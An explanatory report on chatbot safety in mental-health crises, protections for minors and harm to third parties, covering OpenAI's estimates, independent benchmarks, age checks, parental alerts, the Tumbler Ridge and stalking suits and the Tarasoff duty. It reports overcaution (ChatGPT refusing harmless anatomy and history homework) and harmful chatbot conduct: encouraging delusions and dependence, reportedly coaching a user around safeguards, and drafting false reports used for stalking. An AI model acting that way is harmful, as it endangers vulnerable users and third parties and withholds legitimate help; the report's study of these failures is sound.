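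The software's scores include absolute rates, but these measure replies against OpenAI's own definition of a good one. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the rates exaggerate how often ChatGPT fails in normal use. Even so, the version of GPT-5 before the October update did poorly, meeting the company's standard in only 27% of the difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 in August as better in mental health emergencies.

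### Small errors among 800 million people

The estimate of 1.2 million people a week is 0.15% of 800 million users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share stayed the same, that would be more than 1.35 million people a week.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are invented to show the effect of scale.

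| | Showing signs of suicidal planning | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 9,068,000 |
| Not flagged | 120,000 | 790,812,000 | 790,932,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 | 800,000,000 |

The detector would miss 120,000 people a week, and only about 12% of the people it flagged would be those it was meant to find. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, that share would rise to about 57%. But a company usually lowers the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone, which makes the detector miss more people in danger. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

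A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a kind question, but it could do a good deal if it leads to a message to a relative. To review nine million cases a week at five minutes each, OpenAI would need about 4,500 reviewers on duty day and night. Human review is practical only for a much smaller group, such as users who have nominated a contact and show signs of serious risk.

The 1.2 million figure also depends on imperfect detection. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would wrongly add about 400,000 people, a third of the total, while missed cases would make the total too low. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate and warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved.

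### GPT-4o's retirement and the measures of 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had liked in GPT-4o. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure. In the same announcement, it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

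According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Users of those products could therefore still encounter it.

Later that month OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It introduced trusted contacts and safety summaries in May. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases involving suicide and self-harm, safe replies increased by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% when the warning signs came in separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These are again relative changes, so a 50% increase could take a model from 40 safe replies in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90.

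OpenAI also had the summaries scored for accuracy, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a crime novelist as someone at risk, but OpenAI reported that the summaries made little difference to the quality of ordinary conversations.

GPT-5.5's poor results in the tests by Peart and colleagues that summer are consistent with these gains, because the tests left out ChatGPT's extra safeguards and used subtler signs of trouble than the acute cases OpenAI was trying to catch. The results do suggest that the model by itself is still poor at noticing the earlier stages of a user's decline.

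### Thirty questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of RAND, a policy research organisation, led one of the best-known independent studies of chatbots and suicide, published on the day the Raines sued. His team wrote 30 questions, and clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The researchers then put every question to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, producing 9,000 replies (Euronews, 2025). The chatbots' behaviour matched the clinicians' ratings for questions of very low and very high risk but was inconsistent in between. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

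In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five newer models the same questions through both the companies' public chat services and the API, and collected 30,000 replies (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). The table combines their results for the six questions that clinicians rated very high risk and the five they rated high risk.

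| Model | Very high risk: direct answers in the chat service | Very high risk: direct answers through the API | High risk: direct answers in the chat service | High risk: direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6% | Under 1% | 41% | 61% |
| Claude | 0% | 48% | 61% | 95% |
| Gemini | 14% | 16% | 85% | 65% |
| Grok (xAI) | 3% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| Llama (Meta) | Under 1% | 17% | 38% | 80% |

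In tests by Cantor and colleagues, Claude never directly answered a very-high-risk question in Anthropic's own chat service, but it did so almost half the time through the API. Much of the protection in the chat service must therefore come from instructions or filters that Anthropic adds to the model. A company that builds a homework app on Claude may have to add its own. Cantor and colleagues gave the models no instructions through the API, so they expect the results for many real apps to fall between these two.

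OpenAI's model refused almost every very-high-risk question through the API, but ChatGPT answered 35 of 600. Outsiders can't easily find out why, because OpenAI has not published the instructions it gives the model in ChatGPT. Meta hasn't published its chat service's instructions either, though Anthropic and xAI publish theirs.

Direct answers are not always harmful. Some of the questions ask for facts that appear in public health statistics, and about two-thirds of the direct answers to questions in the two riskiest groups also referred the user to help. Refusing can be worse. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok's chat service never gave a direct answer in 100 attempts, while the other four did so at least 90 times.

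The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for harmful content about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse in *Fake Friend* (2025). More than half of the 1,200 prompts produced harmful content, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. The group later found that the newer GPT-5 gave more dangerous responses than GPT-4o, according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

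That result conflicts with OpenAI's claim in August 2025 that GPT-5 was an improvement. The group and OpenAI used different questions and standards, so both could be right about their own tests. The group's results show what ChatGPT could produce in response to risky requests, but not how often ordinary users receive such replies. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) reports that a UK study late in 2025 also found that GPT-5 failed to flag risky behaviour and encouraged delusional beliefs.

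### Whole conversations with the models of 2026

Single questions can't test whether a chatbot notices that a user is getting worse. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had a language model play six people in crisis, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Half the conversations involved suicidal thoughts without a plan, and half explicit planning. The researchers, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, collected the replies from public chatbot services between May and July 2026. They then used another model to check for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including agreeing with harmful beliefs, taking the place of professional care and helping with a plan.

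These are the shares of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour:

- Character.AI: 85.0% with a "best friend" character, 86.7% with a bully and 92.5% with a "therapist"
- Grok 4.3: 82.5%
- Replika: 76.7%
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.8%
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 16.7%
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5: 10.0%

Even the two best chatbots behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. When the user had an explicit suicide plan, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Character.AI's characters also fully recognised the danger less often when the user was planning suicide.

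Chatbots did not always respond safely when they recognised a crisis. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the worst records. The companion apps responded sympathetically but seldom referred users to crisis help. The "therapist" result is especially worrying because a user in distress might well choose that character, as Sewell Setzer reportedly did.

The scoring method is unlikely to explain the large gap between Character.AI and the best general chatbots, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may have been lenient towards another OpenAI model. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the judge's individual decisions. The simulated users also wrote in a style typical of Singapore, including its local form of English, which some models may handle less well.

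Rein and colleagues checked their scoring more thoroughly. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and, for each conversation, revised a list of what a good reply should contain. Three AI judges then scored the models. On a sample of 75 conversations, the AI judges' decisions agreed with those of clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

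The median model met 71.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the requirements for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they left out at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Most of these replies offered some route to human help, but it was usually incomplete or too general. Models did no better when the danger was more urgent.

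Length affects these scores, though a person in crisis may not read a long reply. The top-scoring model wrote replies with a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length, and fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length.

### Whether fewer people come to harm

None of these tests measures whether fewer people are harmed. The independent researchers studied replies to invented users, and OpenAI's estimates from real use also concern replies. Neither followed users to find out whether they sought help, injured themselves or died. Safer replies may not reduce harm, because a user might ignore them or turn to a less careful product after a chatbot refuses a request.

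A company could test whether a new safeguard reduces hospital visits and deaths by giving it to some users before others and letting independent researchers compare the two groups. Because suicide is rare, the study would need a very large number of users, which ChatGPT has. It would also need their consent and access to medical records. Companies replace their models every few months, so the version under study might be gone before the results arrived. An easier first step would be to ask trusted contacts who receive an alert whether they reached the user and whether the user was in danger.

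## Keeping minors safe: age checks, parental controls and bans

Since August 2025, OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta have introduced protections that apply only to minors. A company can try to identify users under 18 and treat them differently, or it can give parents controls and alerts. It can also exclude minors from a product or feature, though a ban keeps out only the minors the company identifies.

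### How the three approaches work

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can type any year, so OpenAI also estimates age from behaviour. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the software estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to its teen version. An adult who objects can send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

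A parent or teenager sets up ChatGPT's parental controls by inviting the other to link accounts, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT won't work and turn off voice, memory, image generation or the use of chats for training. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case. They alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification if they see acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents cannot read the conversations, and either person can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

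Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from "open-ended" chat with its characters by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day at first, then less. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. To identify minors, the company planned to use its own age-checking tool and Persona, and to ask for a face scan or an ID if doubt remained, according to TechBriefly (2025).

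### What the companies did, and when

| Date | Step | What had happened earlier |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta says it will train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters had reported on Meta's internal guidelines two weeks before |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August; the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September |
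| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters | The same inquiry covered Meta |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and other families followed |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins to introduce age prediction | Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "high risk" for teenagers in October 2025 |
| January 2026 | Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters | New Mexico's child-safety suit against Meta was due for trial in February |
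| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | A California court grouped twelve suits over ChatGPT in February |

The order of events does not prove that a lawsuit or report caused the step that followed. For example, OpenAI had published its plan for age prediction four months before the launch. Character.AI, however, said that feedback from regulators and parents had influenced its decision.

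Meta's AI characters are chatbots with personalities, separate from its general assistant. Under its October 2025 plan, parents could turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with the characters. Three months later, Meta decided to withdraw the characters from teenagers altogether until a new version was ready, but to keep the assistant available to them. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those on its chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

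ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings and features within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says it applies automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. It limits violent and sexual content, steers students towards step-by-step help with homework and reminds them to take breaks. Under the updated rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also promised to alert parents about signs of an eating disorder.

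### Sorting 110 million users

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenage users. Its age classifier correctly identifies 95% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 2% of the adults as teenagers.

| | Teenagers | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in the teen version | 9,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 11,500,000 |
| Left in the adult version | 500,000 | 98,000,000 | 98,500,000 |
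| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 110,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly classifies half a million teenagers as adults and puts two million adults in the teen version. About one in six people in the teen version would be an adult, even though the classifier correctly identifies 98% of adults.

An adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to some content and has to send Persona a selfie or an ID to get it back. This is intrusive, but the adult will probably notice the mistake and can correct it. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult version and has little reason to complain, so the error may last for years. This difference is an argument for flagging more people. If the company adjusted the classifier to catch 99% of teenagers, and it then flagged 6% of adults, it would protect another 400,000 teenagers but misclassify another four million adults.

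OpenAI's real classifier has at times done worse at catching minors than the invented one. It classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The report put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so the classifier would have missed about 12 million if that error rate applied to all of them.

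The Journal was reporting on a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats, which OpenAI's own panel of wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed. OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in March 2026, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. Age prediction was therefore also meant to let the company relax its rules for adults. Looser rules for adults increase the potential harm to any teenager the system mistakes for one.

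The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested the classifier in September 2026 for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

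OpenAI told Axios that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A seven-day test can't show what would have happened on the fourteenth day. But a 13-year-old can have many conversations in two weeks, and OpenAI says the protections during the wait are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

That is less than OpenAI first promised. In September 2025, *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said that when the company wasn't confident of someone's age it would "default to the under-18 experience". By January, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) said "a safer experience" instead, which matches its current practice.

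### Alerts that came late or not at all

For parents, the alerts are probably the most important control. Less than a month after OpenAI introduced them, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that they often arrived more than 24 hours after a test conversation about suicide or self-harm.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), a broader test from the University of Texas at Austin, adults used a child's account to send prompts in seven risk areas and monitored the linked parent's inbox. They received no alerts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware, and only occasional ones about physical harm, pornography and health. OpenAI had promised alerts only for acute distress, so the missing alerts in the first four areas don't show that the system failed. The inconsistent alerts about physical harm are more worrying.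 ChatGPT also refused some harmless homework questions, such as those on anatomy or on historical texts containing slurs, and parents were not told about these refusals.

The Youth AI Safety Institute then tested what triggers an alert. Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and played four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent's account received an alert.

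Alerts worked slightly better on older accounts. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of the prompts warranted crisis resources. The account produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, a similar account sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, and also produced two alerts. These arrived within an hour but didn't include the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as the testers continued.

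The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI said instead that parent and teenage accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing took place too soon. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others hadn't. Both explanations could be partly right, and four alerts are too few to establish a rule. But OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft, so until then parents who had just linked accounts would have had no reason to think that the alerts weren't working yet.

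The institute says some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so staff can review a larger share of cases.

### What ChatGPT tells teenagers in crisis

If a parent gets no alert, the teenager's safety depends on how the chatbot replies. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, extreme dieting or sexual role-play. Psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that should be answered with a crisis resource, and the testers sent these to ChatGPT before and after the launch.

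| The reply suggested | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Whether this is a decline depends partly on what counts as a good reply, since a parent or teacher may help more than a hotline. Much of the fall came from prompts about depression, where the share of replies naming a hotline dropped from 63% to 3%. But the share also fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, where the case for a hotline is clearest. Nearly every ChatGPT reply before the launch asked a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did afterwards.

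The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so the difference could be due to either the teen settings or a change in the underlying model. OpenAI told Axios that its own larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s. But the number of referrals can rise even while ChatGPT misses the people who need them. It offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of them called for one.

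ChatGPT also still sounded like a friend. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts. They seemed to depend on the length of a single chat, because none appeared when testers split three-hour sessions across several chats.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It nevertheless gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

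### Families that never link accounts

Almost half of parents were not using the parental controls already available to them, according to a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, cited in Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls*. The survey covered parental controls in general, not ChatGPT's in particular. In August 2026, two Common Sense Media specialists, Torney and Radesky, asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many parents and teenagers had linked their ChatGPT accounts, a number that outsiders didn't have.

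If one family in ten linked accounts in the example above, only a million of the 10 million teenagers could trigger an alert. To link accounts, a parent has to hear about the feature, open an account and get the teenager's agreement, and the teenagers who most need watching may be the least likely to agree.

Teenagers can also get around the controls. Consumer Reports pointed out that they can open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers bypassed quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. During study hours, when new chats are supposed to start in a tutoring mode, they deleted a short prefix from the message and ChatGPT did the whole assignment. OpenAI told Axios that it had allowed this deliberately, after consulting teenagers and education experts, because it meant study hours to be flexible. Parents who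 had set the schedule might have expected stricter enforcement.

The Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's original parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports weak age checks, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the test's conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass". ChatGPT for Teens partly addresses the complaint that they were optional, because the content limits now apply to every account that OpenAI identifies as a teenager's, even if it isn't linked to a parent's account.

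### Privacy, from the company and from parents

Age prediction requires a company to analyse the behaviour of all its users, most of them adults, to find the children. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that, after the launch, adults whom the software had mistaken for teenagers objected to having to prove their age. Estimation is still less intrusive than asking everyone for a document, since most people never have to show one. OpenAI could make the compromise easier to defend by using less of the data it collects. By default, it can train its models on teenagers' chats, as it can on adults'.

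Teenagers also have a claim to privacy from their parents. In the institute's alert test, one invented teenager, a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father, told ChatGPT she feared what he would do if it contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but in a real case the alert could have put her in danger. OpenAI's staff review each case before contacting anyone, although they may have only the chat to go on. OpenAI has also said it may involve the police in a rare emergency if it can't reach a parent. A school counsellor or relative the teenager had chosen in advance would sometimes be a better contact. OpenAI offers adults a trusted-contact feature that works this way.

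### Teenagers who are cut off

Before Character.AI's ban took effect, Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost their chatbots. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern asked the state to issue a public warning. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teen online safety, gradually reduced teenagers' hours on its chatbots, and given users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers.

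Some users of Replika and GPT-4o reacted badly when those products changed, so it is reasonable to worry that losing a chatbot could harm some teenagers. That worry is also partly a reason to act sooner, because a teenager who would be in danger without a chatbot is already dangerously dependent on it, and the attachment may grow the longer the company waits. This supports withdrawing access gradually, with a person available to help rather than just a list of websites.

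A ban may also send teenagers to other chatbots. Common Sense Media found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not effectively identify teenagers and that its Kids Mode didn't work. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI did worst and Grok did almost as badly. A teenager who moved from Character.AI to Grok would therefore gain little, and one who moved from ChatGPT to Grok would probably be worse off. This weakens the case for excluding teenagers from the safer products, but it is a weaker argument for letting them use Character.AI. If every company had to meet the same standard, as some new laws require, teenagers would have fewer unsafe products to move to.

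### Whose job it is

Parental controls leave parents with work that some critics think the company should do. One of them, Cherkin, told Consumer Reports that "any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents". A parent with two jobs or little English is less likely to find the settings, so the product may offer the least protection to children who are already the least supervised at home.

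OpenAI presents the parental controls as a way for families to guide how ChatGPT works in their homes. There is good reason to offer them, since parents know things about their children that no classifier can infer. But the controls don't excuse weak default settings, and OpenAI has accepted part of the responsibility for teenagers' safety by applying its teen protections automatically.

Outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI's protections for teenagers work. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, said that nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI published its rules for under-18s and some test results. By October it had not released data on how well each feature worked, such as how many teenagers the age classifier misses, how many families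 have linked accounts or how long an alert takes to reach a parent, although it could calculate all three from its own records.

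## Harm to people other than the user

Crisis lines, age checks and parental alerts protect the person using the chatbot, but they do little for people whom a user attacks, whose photographs a user turns into sexual images, or whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. These people never accepted terms of service or saw a warning.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

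OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and an automated system had flagged the messages. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it. A spokesperson later said the activity had not reached the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

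British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation and OpenAI's account could both be true, because staff may have recommended a call that the company's rules did not require.

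The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT because she opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company first contacted the RCMP about her after the shooting.

Accounts also differ on what ChatGPT told her. The magazine *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources for part of its reporting, wrote that the chatbot had advised her on how to get around its safeguards and had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her requests and suggested more than 500 times that she get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also says her use fell by more than 90% after she complained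 about the stricter replies of autumn 2025 and said she would switch to another AI model.

Those figures help OpenAI defend how ChatGPT behaved, but they help less on the question of what the company could have known. A user who receives 1,800 refusals has made many requests that the model is supposed to refuse, and OpenAI's systems could have counted them at the time.

### From a flag to a call to the police

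OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The table compares the thresholds in that document with what happened to Van Rootselaar's first account under the earlier rules.

| Stage | Threshold in April 2026 | The account in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Signals that may indicate a breach of the rules or harmful activity | Software flagged it |
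| Human review | A trained reviewer asks whether the chat breaks the rules or suggests that the user may commit violence | Staff found a breach |
| Ban | A "bannable offense" | OpenAI closed the account |
| Deeper investigation | "Indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm" | About a dozen staff discussed it |
| Police | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI made no referral |

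OpenAI now applies its threshold for referring users to the police differently, though the threshold sounds almost the same as before. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter two weeks after the shooting that reviewers used to look for "credible and imminent planning". Under the newer criteria, a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company's language has also become firmer. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer a case of imminent danger to the police, as quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, whereas the April document says that it notifies them.

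O'Leary said OpenAI had adopted the looser criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts the company had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought Van Rootselaar's chats back to someone's attention in time to call the police.

OpenAI promised the Canadian government direct contacts with the country's police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds at which its software flags violence. These promises are all voluntary. In the spring Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The policy still uses the word "imminent", which would not normally describe an attack eight months away. If OpenAI would now refer that account to the police, its staff must be reading the word broadly, which an outsider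 could not have predicted from the text.

### An alleged stalker's account

Mistakes can also happen earlier, when a company reviews a flagged account. A woman suing OpenAI anonymously alleges that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her, wrote false clinical reports that portrayed her as dangerous, and encouraged him to send her death threats. He passed the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI's software flagged him in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account. A human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, although his chats named people he was targeting.

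Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and he later left a mental health facility because of what the complaint calls a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman says she had already sent the company a notice of abuse. She sued on 9 April.

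On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers copies of the man's chats. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, and it was a small burden on the company because the account was already suspended. It matters because the judge acted within days to protect someone who said she was in danger, while most suits against chatbot companies seek compensation after a death. She was able to ask for the order because she knew who was threatening her and that he used ChatGPT, whereas the children in Tumbler Ridge did not know either of these things.

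### The duty that therapists owe

American law does not generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

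In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps, depending on the facts. The duty arises from the therapist's relationship with the patient and applies even if the therapist has never met the victim.

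In 1980 the same court limited the duty to warn when it refused to hold a county liable for not warning a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there, and who did so after his release. Under a California statute, therapists can now be liable for failing to warn only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

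The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the court to find that OpenAI has a comparable duty. OpenAI replied in a motion to dismiss that it does not have a therapist's "special duty to warn". The unredacted motion became public on 7 December 2026; OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

OpenAI makes a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It later asked the court to dismiss three suits and said it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT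 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow denies that the constitutional protection of speech shields the company, an issue that also comes up in the suits over suicides. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which says it shared relevant chats with the police after the shooting, according to Particle News.

### How far the comparison holds

A therapist agrees to treat a particular person, meets them face to face, and is trained to judge how dangerous they are. OpenAI provides software to more than 900 million people a week and has never examined any of them. But many users tell ChatGPT what they would tell a therapist, and the company designed it to respond with sympathy. The comparison is reasonable if the duty depends on a relationship in which people confide, but much weaker if it depends on professional skill in predicting violence.

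OpenAI's knowledge also differed from case to case. The company may be right that nobody there knew what the Florida gunman intended. It can't make that argument as easily about Van Rootselaar, because employees had read her messages, considered calling the police, and knew enough to ban her, even though they did not know when or where she would attack.

The requirement of an identifiable victim is probably the plaintiffs' largest obstacle in Tumbler Ridge. If her chats named no target, the case resembles the one about the unnamed child, which the victim's parents lost. The stalking case is much closer to *Tarasoff* because the complaint alleges that a reviewer had access to the names. A suit over a North Carolina woman is also much closer. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, she allegedly received a "personalized plan" from ChatGPT for murdering her husband. A rule that protects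 a named husband but not a school full of children seems perverse, but courts drew the line there partly because warning the general public does little good. That reasoning is less convincing when the proposed warning is to the police, who can visit the user's home without knowing who the intended victim is.

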